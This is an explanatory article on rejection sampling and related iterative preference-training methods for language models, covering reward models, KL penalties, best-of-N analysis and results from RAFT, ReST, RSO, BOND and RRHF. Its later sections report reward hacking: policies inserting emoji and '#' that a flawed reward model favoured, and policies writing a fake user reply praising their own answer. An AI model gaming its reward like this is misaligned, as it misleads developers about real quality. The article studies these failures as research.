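# Rejection sampling and other iterative methods for training language models on preferences

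## Background: training on preferences in rounds

Preference training comes late in a language model's development. Developers collect judgements, from people or another AI system, about which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and adjust the model so that it writes more responses of the preferred kind. Many developers do this in rounds. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a second model scores them, the first model learns from the result, and the cycle starts again with the updated model. In the simplest version, rejection sampling, the model learns only from the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Other methods also use the low-scoring responses, or repeat the cycle after every small batch of prompts.

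The wider family of methods is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) takes as the main early reference a 2017 experiment in which people compared clips of programs playing Atari games. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) set the standard three-stage recipe for language models: instruction tuning, then training a reward model, then optimising against that reward model. According to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training by 2026.

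### From text predictor to policy

A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common. Instruction tuning continues next-token training on example conversations, usually scoring the model only on its predictions of the response tokens. Afterwards, the model answers "Paris".

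Preference training normally starts from this instruction-tuned model, which is then called the policy. For any prompt $x$, the policy assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$. Sampling from this distribution can give different responses to the same prompt, and the methods that follow depend on having this variety to choose from.

### What a reward score means

The training data consists of preference pairs, each containing a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In *Lecture 2*, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air scatters short wavelengths more than long ones, and the other says that light interacts with the atmosphere "and stuff". The annotator picks the first, and the pair records only that choice, not how good either response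 was.

A reward model turns such choices into numbers. It is typically a language model with one small extra layer, which reads the model's internal state at the last token and outputs a single score $r(x,y)$. To fit the scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength $p > 0$, and a judge prefers A to B with probability $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$ and dividing through gives

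$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The difference between two responses' scores therefore predicts how often judges will prefer one to the other. A difference of 0 means an even split. If A scores one point higher, judges should prefer it about 73% of the time, rising to 88% at two points and 95% at three; each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected}))$ over the pairs. The loss on a pair is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.05 when the chosen response is three points ahead, and 3.05 when it is three points behind, so the pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly have the most influence on training.

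The formula uses only differences between scores, so a single score has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory text, makes the stronger point that the constant added to the scores can vary by prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt and subtracting 2 from the score of every response to another leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The training data doesn't determine whether a response that scores 1.4 on a cooking question is better than one that scores 0.9 on a tax question. When two policies answer the same prompts and one reward model scores both, the constants cancel, so the difference between their average scores is at least well defined.

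The average lead of one policy over another can't be converted directly into a win rate. Suppose policy A leads policy B by 4 points on half the prompts and trails by 2 on the rest. Its average lead is 1 point, for which the formula gives a win rate of 73%. But applying the formula to each half separately gives 98% and 12%, or 55% overall.

Scores from two different reward models are even harder to compare, because both the zero point and the spread of the scores vary. The spread depends on how consistent the annotators were, how long training ran and which variant of the loss the developers chose. Llama 2 used a margin term that requires larger gaps for pairs with a stronger stated preference, while *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used a "scaled" Bradley-Terry loss. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that for optimising a policy, a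 reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so any monotonic transformation of the true reward is enough. This holds exactly for picking the best of several responses to a prompt, so two reward models can pick the same response every time and still give quite different scores.

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) scored responses from Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, with two reward models whose training data largely overlapped. The average score was 1.246 on the first and 0.922 on the second. After Alpaca was fine-tuned on answers written by GPT-4, its average rose by 0.93 on the first and 0.75 on the second. Two papers that use different reward models could therefore report gains of 0.9 and 0.7 for the same improvement.

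The formula also cannot represent some preferences. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no three scores can reproduce that pattern. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) starts from this limitation, but single-score reward models remain the common choice.

### The objective: reward minus a penalty for drift

Given a reward model, the obvious aim is a policy whose responses score as high as possible. Taken alone, this aim would favour a policy that repeats whatever single response scores highest, and it would throw away much of what pretraining taught. The common objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

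$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The reference model is usually the instruction-tuned model from which training began, but it can be a later checkpoint. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. To estimate it, one samples responses from the policy, computes the log-probability of each under both models, and averages the difference. The unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and the policy splits it 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37 nats. If the two models are identical, it is zero. Practitioners often call KL divergence a distance, but it is not a true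 one because swapping the models changes the result, in this example to 0.51 nats.

The weight $\beta$ sets the price of a nat in units of reward. The objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their scores differ by 1, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ writes the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. At $\beta = 0.1$ the same difference counts as 10, and the odds become about 22,000 to 1. Constants that depend only on the prompt drop out here too, but the spread of the scores still matters. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a value of $\beta$ tuned for one reward model may not suit another.

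Not every method includes the penalty explicitly. Plain rejection sampling has no KL term in its loss, and any limit on how far the policy moves comes from training only on text it already generates.

### One round, and the choices inside it

Most of these methods follow the same steps. The developer chooses a set of prompts, often reusing those from instruction tuning, which Lambert notes can cause some overfitting. The current policy then generates $N$ responses to each prompt. Sampling has to be random enough for the responses to differ, and developers commonly set the temperature, which controls that randomness, between 0.7 and 1.0. The reward model scores every response, and a selection rule uses the scores to build training data from the responses. The developer trains the policy on this data, and the next round starts from the updated policy.

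*Adversarial Preference Optimization* sampled four responses to each of about 66,000 prompts from the HH set, Anthropic's public collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. This meant generating and scoring about 264,000 responses. Rejection sampling then trains on a quarter of them.

The methods implement the outline differently. In the table, iterative DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of responses, then repeats the training with fresh pairs. PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization) are policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of each response according to its reward.

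| Choice | Rejection sampling | Iterative DPO | PPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | From 4 to 30 or more | Two or more | One or more in PPO; a group in GRPO |
| Which ones enter training | The highest-scoring | A better and a worse one, as a pair | All |
| Use of losing responses | None | Training pushes them down relative to the winner | Training pushes them down if they fall below a baseline |
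| When the updated policy takes over the sampling | Next round | Next round | Next batch, or close to it |
| Reward model between rounds | Same one, or retrained | Same one, or retrained | Usually the same within a run; sometimes retrained between runs |
| Weights the next round starts from | Latest policy, or the original model | Latest policy, or the original model | Latest policy |
| Reference model | None in the loss | Original model, or last round's policy | Usually the original model |

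These are typical settings, and real recipes mix them. The row on starting weights is easy to overlook, but it determines what carries over between rounds. Changes to the weights accumulate if each round starts from the latest policy, whereas only the training data carries over if each round starts from the original model. Lambert describes the fine-tuning step of rejection sampling as applying to "the starting checkpoint" in one place and to "the current version of the model" in another. These are the same weights in the first round, but the two descriptions give different procedures from the second round on, and papers do not always state which one was used.

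### Rounds, epochs and steps

A round is one pass of sampling, scoring and updating. An epoch is one pass over a fixed set of data, and a gradient step is a single adjustment of the weights on one batch. If a round of rejection sampling selects 66,000 responses, training on them for one epoch in batches of 128 takes about 516 gradient steps. A second epoch would double the number of steps but reuse the same responses.

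Papers use all three terms inconsistently. *Adversarial Preference Optimization* trains its reward models for "one epoch", meaning one pass over the data, but also reports "three-epoch" alignment, meaning three rounds with a new reward model in each. Lambert refers to the five "RLHF steps" of Llama 2, each an entire round. In policy-gradient methods, a "step" is smaller. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports runs of 100 steps and 25,600 sampled answers, or 256 fresh answers per step, so each step is a very small round. A fair comparison between "three iterations" of one method and "three epochs" of another depends on how often the policy generated new responses and how many gradient steps it took in between.

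### Distribution shift

Generating new responses causes a problem for the reward model, whose training pairs came from an earlier policy. After an update the policy writes differently, perhaps at greater length or with more lists, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its data. This problem is called distribution shift. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that accurate predictions on the distribution that produced the comparisons do not guarantee accurate predictions on the distribution the optimised policy now produces.

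Suppose people prefer longer answers, but only up to about 300 words, and every answer in the training pairs has between 50 and 200 words. A reward model that has learned "longer is better" predicts the preferences in these pairs very well. It also does well on held-out pairs, which come from the same range. If the policy then starts to write 600-word answers, the reward keeps rising even though people like the answers less. This is an example of overoptimisation, in which the training reward rises while true quality stalls or falls.

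*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even with unlimited comparisons from the initial policy, the fitted reward model is the best available approximation to human judgement only for that policy's responses, which typically means only for the first training step. After that, the reward model is fitted to the wrong distribution, and the policy updates inherit its error. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, which seems a safe assumption because the model reduces them to a single number. A reward model that could represent them exactly, and was trained on broad enough data, would stay correct however the policy changed.

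How quickly the damage occurs has to be measured, and sometimes it doesn't occur. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on questions with known answers and checked the reward against the answer key on every sample the policy wrote. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. The reward's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.074 on average, compared with 0.141 for a more conventional judge built on the same model. These results are encouraging, but the run was short, and correctness is a much steadier target than preference.

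The KL penalty slows the drift by keeping the policy's responses close to the text the reward model was trained on. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's current responses addresses the cause, but requires more annotation in every round. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, advises developers to judge a trained policy by independent tests as well as by the reward model that trained it. The easiest way to do this is to use a second reward model only for testing. This avoids errors specific to the first model, but if the second model's comparisons come from the same old responses, the new policy has drifted just as far from its training data.

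## Rejection sampling: what one round does and what repeating it does

Rejection sampling turns preference training into ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own highest-scoring responses. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) set out the procedure in *RAFT* (reward-ranked fine-tuning) and tested it on the HH set, starting from a LLaMA-7B model already tuned on the set's chosen responses.

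### The algorithm

One round has four steps.

1. Draw a batch of prompts. Dong and colleagues used 2,048 per round.
2. Sample $N$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_N$ to each prompt from the current policy, at a chosen temperature.
3. Score every response and keep the winner for each prompt, $y^{*}(x)=\arg\max_i r(x,y_i)$.
4. Fine-tune the current policy on the winners. Dong and colleagues made two passes over them.

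Rounds continue until the average reward levels off. The loss in step 4 is the negative log-likelihood of the winners, summed over their tokens and averaged over the batch $B$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{*}(x)\mid x\big) = -\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\big(y^{*}_t\mid x, y^{*}_{<t}\big).$$

The reward is used only to choose the training text and doesn't appear in this loss, so a winner that led by three points counts as much as one that led by 0.01. If the policy fit the winners' distribution perfectly, it would then write in one attempt what used to take $N$ attempts and a reward model.

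Developers can explicitly limit drift by changing how responses are ranked. Dong and colleagues tried subtracting $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$ from each score, where $\pi$ is the current policy and $\pi_0$ is the starting policy. This penalizes responses that the current policy is much more likely to write than the starting policy was. With $N=8$, raising $\beta$ from 0 to 0.1 kept the policy closer to its starting point but lowered the final test reward from 2.14 to 2.03.

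### Which responses to keep

Taking the best response to each prompt guarantees that every prompt contributes one example. The alternative is to generate one response to each of many prompts and keep the top $1/N$ of the whole batch. Dong and colleagues consider this more sample-efficient when scores are comparable across prompts, but they mainly used the per-prompt version because scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model usually aren't. A batch-wide ranking could fill the training set with mediocre answers to prompts whose scores happen to include a high constant.

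A fixed threshold also compares responses across prompts. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) uses one for machine translation, with a learned quality metric as the reward. The method separates generation from training. In a "Grow" step, the policy writes many translations of each source sentence, which are pooled with the original human translations. Each of several "Improve" steps then fine-tunes the policy on only the translations that score above a threshold. The threshold rises between steps, for example from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each rise leaves fewer but higher-scoring translations, so the method also lowers the learning rate to limit overfitting. After the last Improve step, the policy generates a new pool. RAFT is roughly the special case with one Improve step per Grow step and a threshold set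 at a fixed quantile.

Both loops raised the average reward. On a German-English benchmark, it was 70.9 on a 100-point scale after supervised training and 71.9 after training on the unfiltered pool. Four Improve steps on the same 16 million samples raised it to 77.8. A second Grow step, with another 16 million samples and three Improve steps, raised it to 83.1.

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that, with preference-based scores, training on every response above a threshold did much worse than training on the best response. After one round of each method on Reddit summaries, a large language model compared the results with the reference summaries. The policy trained on the best response won 54% of the time, and the one trained on everything above 0.7 won 34%. On the helpfulness part of the HH set, the figures were 25%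 and 16%. This is consistent with the concern about comparing scores across prompts, but a badly chosen threshold would produce the same result. A single round also leaves out the rising thresholds that are the main idea of ReST.

*Beyond Human Data* (2023) simplified ReST to one generation step and one training step per round, and applied it to mathematics and programming problems. It treats each round as an iteration of expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical algorithm. The expectation step reweights the policy's samples by their likelihood of earning a high reward, and the maximisation step fits the policy to the reweighted samples. If both steps are exact, a lower bound on the log-probability of success never falls from one round to the next. This guarantee applies only to the reward used in training, so it is less useful when that reward is inaccurate.

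### How far best-of-N moves the policy

The effect of picking the best of $N$ has a simple exact form. For a given prompt, let $F(s)$ be the probability that one sampled response scores at most $s$. The best of $N$ responses scores at most $s$ only if all $N$ do. The draws are independent, so this has probability

$$F_N(s)=F(s)^N.$$

Suppose 90% of responses score below 2. The best of four then stays below 2 with probability $0.9^4$, or 66%.

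How the probability of a response changes depends on the percentile of its score, $u=F(s)$, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The winner's percentile has density $N u^{N-1}$, the derivative of $u^N$, so best-of-4 multiplies the probability of each response by $4u^3$. This factor is 4 at the very top, 2.9 at the 90th percentile, 0.5 at the median and 0.004 at the 10th percentile. Best-of-$N$ can't make any response more than $N$ times as likely.

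This multiplier also gives the KL divergence from the original policy, which is the average of its logarithm over the winners:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\,\log\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\,du=\log N+(N-1)\int_0^1 N u^{N-1}\log u\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The last step follows because the remaining integral equals $-1/N$. The result is 0.64 nats for $N=4$ and 3.17 nats for $N=64$. It does not depend on the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the reward model.

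Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as an equality, is in general only an upper bound. The derivation above assumes that scores vary continuously, so that the same response never turns up twice. But a language model has a finite set of possible responses, and for some prompts a few of them have most of the probability. In their example, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-4 returns the better answer 15 times out of 16, so the true divergence is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At $N=64$ the model almost always gives the better answer. The true divergence can't exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 3.17 and keeps growing with $N$.

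Beirami and colleagues also bound the error. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. With $N=64$ and $\delta$ at one in a million, that is 0.008 nats, so the formula is safe for paragraphs of open-ended text. It can be far off for yes-or-no questions, multiple choice and short factual answers. For such cases they propose an estimate based on $\varepsilon$, the probability that the original policy gave to the response that won:

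$$d_N(\varepsilon)=(1-\varepsilon)^N\Big(\log N+(N-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\tfrac{N-1}{N}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^N}{\varepsilon}.$$

Averaging this over many winners gives the estimate. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny, the estimate reduces to the old formula. In the two-answer example with $N=4$, it is 0.50, much closer to the true 0.46. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimate's average never falls below the true divergence. They have not proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical trials.

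The same paper bounds the win rate of best-of-$N$ against the original policy. The $N$ candidates and one extra response from the original policy are $N+1$ independent draws from the same distribution. If ties are impossible, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the $N$ candidates beats the extra response with probability $N/(N+1)$. Best-of-4 therefore wins at most 80% of comparisons. This bound applies when the reward model that selected the response also judges the comparison, but human judges may prefer the selected response much less often.

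### Copying the whole best-of-N distribution

Rejection sampling trains the policy on one draw from the best-of-$N$ distribution for each prompt. Training can use more of the information in the samples through the multiplier $N u^{N-1}$, which determines how likely every sampled response should become, including those that lost. Setting a response's target probability then only requires estimating its percentile $u$.

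*BOND* (best-of-N distillation; Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains the policy to match the best-of-$N$ distribution. Fitting the winners by negative log-likelihood minimises the forward KL divergence, from the best-of-$N$ distribution to the policy. This heavily penalises the policy for missing anything that the winners include, so a policy that can't match them exactly tends to spread itself too widely. The backward KL divergence penalises the policy for writing things that rarely win, which tends to concentrate it on a few safe responses. BOND uses a weighted combination of the two, called the Jeffreys divergence. It also works iteratively from an anchor model that is updated during training, so the policy can approach a large $N$ in smaller stages. Sessa and colleagues report that Gemma models trained this way outperformed those trained with other RLHF algorithms on several benchmarks.

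### Statistical rejection sampling

In statistics, rejection sampling is a different and much older procedure, and Liu and colleagues apply it to preference training under the name RSO. It aims to draw responses from $\pi^{*}$, the policy that is optimal under the KL penalty, using samples from the reference model. Each candidate $y$ faces a lottery, and the procedure accepts it with probability

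$$\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)-r_{\max}}{\beta}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the highest score among the candidates not yet accepted. The reference model writes $y$ with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, and the lottery keeps it with a probability proportional to $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. The product of the two has exactly the form of $\pi^{*}$.

At $\beta=0.5$, three candidates with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0 have acceptance probabilities of 100%, 37% and 2%. At $\beta=5$, the probabilities are 100%, 90% and 67%, so few candidates are rejected. As $\beta$ approaches zero, only the top-scoring candidate is accepted, and the procedure becomes best-of-$N$. Unlike best-of-$N$, rejection sampling depends on the size of the differences between scores, so multiplying every score by ten would change which candidates it accepts.

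Liu and colleagues object that best-of-$N$ trusts the reward model too much because it has no regularisation. This is true in the limit of infinite $N$, where all the probability goes to the top-scoring response. With 64 candidates, however, the selected responses stay within 3.17 nats of the reference model. Best-of-$N$ limits the drift through $N$, much as the other procedure does through $\beta$.

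In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the reference model wrote 64 candidates per prompt, and statistical rejection sampling reduced them to 8. A reward model then labelled pairs of these, and the policy trained on the pairs with a loss that uses both the preferred and the rejected response. The win rate on Reddit summaries was 72%, compared with 54% for RAFT, but most of that lead comes from the pairs. Pairs of ordinary samples, built without the rejection step, gave 69% whether they came from 8 samples or 64. By this measure the rejection step added about three points, and on the HH set it added between one and two. Human raters saw a larger difference. On the summaries, they chose the policy trained with the rejection step 48% of the time and the one trained without it 10%, and most of the remaining choices went to a policy trained on the original human comparisons.

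### Three rounds of best-of-4

Suppose the policy imitates its winners perfectly after each round, so that one response from the new policy has the same score distribution as a best-of-4 winner from the old one. By the formula $F^N$, the distribution is $F^4$ after the first round, $(F^4)^4=F^{16}$ after the second, and $F^{64}$ after the third. In this idealised case, three rounds of best-of-4 therefore give the same score distribution as one round of best-of-64.

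This holds for any score distribution. To calculate the size of the gain, we also assume that the starting policy's scores are normally distributed, and we measure the gain in standard deviations of those scores.

| After round | Score distribution | Total rise in mean score | Rise in this round | KL from the starting policy | Responses written per prompt so far | Responses for the same result in one round |
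|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $F^4$ | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.64 nats | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | $F^{16}$ | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.84 nats | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | $F^{64}$ | 2.34 | 0.58 | 3.17 nats | 12 | 64 |

Working in rounds is appealing because each round adds to the number of responses written but multiplies the equivalent $N$ (last two columns). The equivalent $N$ multiplies because each round samples from a policy that already writes as well as the previous round's winners.

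Each round still raises the average score by less than the one before. As the policy improves, the standard deviation of its scores falls, from 0.70 after the first round to 0.54 after the second and 0.45 after the third, so the best of four samples is closer to the average. Yet by the reward model's ranking, each new policy beats its predecessor 80% of the time, so a constant win rate doesn't imply constant gains in score.

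The policy moves away from the starting policy faster with each round. Its divergence from the previous round's policy is 0.64 nats per round, which adds up to 1.91 over three rounds, but its divergence from the starting policy is 3.17 nats by then. A paper that reports only the divergence within each round will therefore understate the total change.

If imitation is perfect, a round ends at the same distribution whether it starts from the latest weights or the original ones. Statistical rejection sampling also compounds if each round takes the previous policy as its reference model. Three rounds at a given $\beta$ then multiply the starting probabilities by $\exp(3r/\beta)$, the same as one round at $\beta/3$.

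### Where real rounds fall short

RAFT's results fall well short of this ideal. At a temperature of 0.7, the starting policy's average reward was 0.77 and its best-of-8 winners averaged 3.41, so a single perfect round should have brought the policy to 3.41. Dong and colleagues repeated rounds until the reward levelled off, and reached 2.20, which means they achieved a little over half of that gain. They don't state whether the 3.41 was measured on training or test prompts, so a difference between the two may explain some of the shortfall. At a temperature of 1.0, runs with $N=8$ took 15 to 18 rounds to level off, whereas 15 perfect rounds would be equivalent to choosing the best of $8^{15}$, or about 35 trillion, samples.

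ReST came closer. Its best policy needed fewer than 10 samples per sentence to match the reward that the supervised starting model reached with the best of 200. If training had simply raised $F$ to a power, that power would have been above 20.

The policy imitates the winners imperfectly because it is trained on one winner per prompt, with no indication of what made that answer win. It can pick up features that winners share across many prompts, such as a habit of giving concrete steps, but it generally can't pick up the lucky choice of an example that made one particular answer good. Repeated passes over the same winners raise the probability of those exact texts, which helps little on new prompts. Dong and colleagues saw this at a temperature of 0.7, where the reward was much lower on test prompts than on training prompts.

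Rejection sampling can only select from what the policy already writes, so with too few samples it can miss rare correct solutions. If the policy solves a problem 2% of the time, 32 attempts have a 52% chance of containing no correct solution. A correctness filter then drops the prompt from the round, while best-of-$N$ keeps it and trains the policy on the highest-scoring wrong answer.

Selection does little when the samples for a prompt are alike. If a policy gives the same short answer 90% of the time, four samples will all be that answer 66% of the time, which leaves nothing to choose between. Fine-tuning on that answer then makes it even more likely. Sometimes the texts differ but their scores are nearly equal, so small errors in the reward model decide which one is selected. The loss gives all these prompts the same weight as any other. More prompts end up like this as the policy's responses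 lose variety over repeated rounds.

**Selection favours reward model errors.** A response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and choosing the highest score favours both. Suppose each score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of four responses then scores 1.46 points above average, with 0.73 from quality and 0.73 from error. In this simple model, the true gain is half the measured gain at every $N$, so three perfect rounds would raise the score by 3.31 and quality by 1.66. A test reward model whose errors were independent of the first model's would measure only the gain in quality.

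Quality never falls in this example because the errors are random. It can fall when the errors are systematic, because a policy can learn them. In an early version of the RAFT experiments, the reward model wrongly favoured responses containing emoji and the "#" symbol, and the policy soon began inserting both at random in its text. Dong and colleagues noticed that the selected responses were losing variety, and they cleaned or deleted the affected ones before training. This kind of inspection is easy because sampling and training are separate steps.

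They also trained policies on two weaker reward models while tracking the score from a stronger one, used as a stand-in for the truth. The stronger model's score rose and then fell, while the training reward was still rising or had flattened out. The drop was much worse with the smallest reward model, which had 124 million parameters. Similarly, human raters preferred every ReST variant to the supervised baseline but didn't rank the variants in the order of their rewards. Human ratings were highest after one Grow step, even though a second raised the reward further. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect distribution shift and suggest retraining the reward model on fresh human judgements between Grow steps.

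Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead change the reward model so that it has fewer errors for selection to exploit. They fine-tune it to predict the human comparisons correctly while giving the responses picked by its own best-of-$N$ selection low scores relative to a reference policy's responses. The first aim keeps scores high where the comparisons support them, and the second lowers scores where the comparisons provide little evidence. On Reddit summaries, this raised the win rate of best-of-$N$ responses against human-written ones from 32.0% to 39.2%. These responses were selected at inference time, and the policy was not fine-tuned on them.

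### Choosing N and the temperature, and what they cost

Larger values of $N$ give better winners, but with rapidly diminishing returns. If scores are normally distributed, the winner scores on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean at $N=8$, 1.77 at $N=16$ and 2.07 at $N=32$. Each doubling of $N$ doubles the compute spent on generation and adds about a third of a standard deviation, slightly less each time. Dong and colleagues found a similar pattern in trained policies. At a temperature of 0.85, final test rewards were 2.18, 2.25 and 2.33 for the same three values of $N$.

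Raising the sampling temperature spreads the scores out, which helps selection, but it also lowers the average score. In RAFT the lower average mattered more. The starting policy's best-of-8 reward fell from 3.41 at a temperature of 0.7 to 2.48 at 1.0. The trained policies ended much closer together, at 2.20 and 2.14, and the one trained at 1.0 wrote more varied text. Raising $N$ to 32 at a temperature of 1.0 increased the trained policy's reward to 2.29. Dong and colleagues recommend the highest temperature at which the starting policy still writes sensibly, with a larger $N$ to make up for the lower reward. If the temperature is too high, responses contain random symbols and training becomes unstable.

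Most of the text generated in a round is never used for training. With 2,048 prompts and up to 128 tokens per response, sampling $N=8$ responses per prompt produces 16,384 responses, or up to 2.1 million tokens, and $N=32$ produces four times as many. But at a temperature of 1.0, runs with $N=32$ levelled off after 10 to 12 rounds, compared with 15 to 18 for $N=8$.

| RAFT at a temperature of 1.0 | $N=8$ | $N=32$ |
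|---|---|---|
| Rounds until the reward levelled off | 15 to 18 | 10 to 12 |
| Responses written in total | 246,000 to 295,000 | 655,000 to 786,000 |
| Tokens written, at most | 31 to 38 million | 84 to 101 million |
| Time on eight A40 GPUs | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| Final test reward | 2.14 | 2.29 |

The totals for responses and tokens follow from the settings. The larger $N$ required generating about 2.7 times as much text but took only 1.4 times as long, because generation is efficient in large batches and fewer rounds mean less time fine-tuning and loading models.

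Reusing samples is another way to reduce computation. ReST uses one pool of samples for several Improve steps, but this means training on text from an increasingly outdated policy. Winners from one model can also train another. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo-2.7B on best-of-32 responses from LLaMA-7B, its reward rose from −1.23 to 0.74, compared with 0.21 when it trained on its own winners. A developer with models of several sizes could therefore sample once, with the strongest model, and train all of them on the winners.

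## Methods that also learn from the rejected responses

A round of best-of-4 rejection sampling discards three scored responses for every one it keeps. Each took as much compute to generate as the one kept, and they are examples of what the policy currently does badly. Training only on the winners doesn't reliably make such responses less likely. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned policies on only the preferred response of each pair and found that the probability of the rejected response rose too (*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*). Two answers to the same prompt usually share a topic, a format and much of their wording, so training on one tends to make the other more likely.

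### RRHF: a ranking term added to rejection sampling

RRHF (rank responses to align human feedback) keeps the rejection sampling loss and adds a term for the order of the other responses. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, first compute each response's average log-probability per token under the policy:

$$p_i=\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t}).$$

With $r_i$ as the reward of response $i$ and $y^{*}$ as the highest-scoring response, the loss is

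$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}}=\sum_{r_i<r_j}\max(0,\;p_i-p_j)\;-\;\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y^{*}_t\mid x,y^{*}_{<t}).$$

Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and average log-probabilities of −1.2, −0.9 and −1.5. Only the first two are in the wrong order, so the ranking term is 0.3, and minimizing it raises the first response's log-probability and lowers the second's. The third response contributes nothing unless its average log-probability exceeds that of one of the others. The term is zero whenever the order is right, however small the gaps between log-probabilities, and it doesn't depend on the size of the reward differences.

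Yuan and colleagues tested RRHF on the HH set with three 7B models: LLaMA, Alpaca, and a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on the set's chosen responses. The starting policy generated four responses to each prompt, and the training data also included the set's chosen and rejected responses. The same GPT-J reward model, trained on the HH set, scored responses in both training and testing. The results therefore measure only how well each method raises that reward.

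| Starting model | Before training | After PPO | After RRHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | −1.89 | −1.62 | −1.34 |
| Alpaca | −1.18 | −1.03 | −1.03 |
| Alpaca, fine-tuned on HH | −1.46 | −1.25 | −1.19 |

Human annotators compared the two Alpaca policies and preferred RRHF in 27 cases and PPO in 25, with 48 ties. The PPO runs used a software library's settings for a different model, so better tuning might have improved their results.

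Removing the ranking term gives a more useful comparison for rejection sampling. In a run that sampled by beam search, which looks for high-probability responses, Alpaca started at −1.18 and reached −1.03 with the full loss and −1.14 without the ranking term. Imitating the best response therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the gain.

The source of the responses also mattered. The next table shows Alpaca's results with different training data. "Own responses" come from a beam search that forces the four responses to differ from one another.

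| Training responses | Average reward of the best one per prompt | Reward after training |
|---|---|---|
| HH pair only | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Own responses only | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| Both, round 1 | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| Both, round 2 | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| Both, round 3 | −0.65 | −0.94 |

Training on the HH pairs alone made Alpaca worse, and all three starting models ended at the same −1.31. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the trained policy's reward ends up close to that of the best responses in its training data. This fits the first round well, where the gap is 0.07, but the gap grows to 0.29 by the third. Reward hacking probably explains much of the increase. Some policies had learned to continue past the end of their turn and write a user's reply praising the answer, which the reward model scored highly. Yuan and colleagues cut off such text when testing but not in the training data, and report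 that if they leave it in when testing, the test rewards stay close to those of the best training responses.

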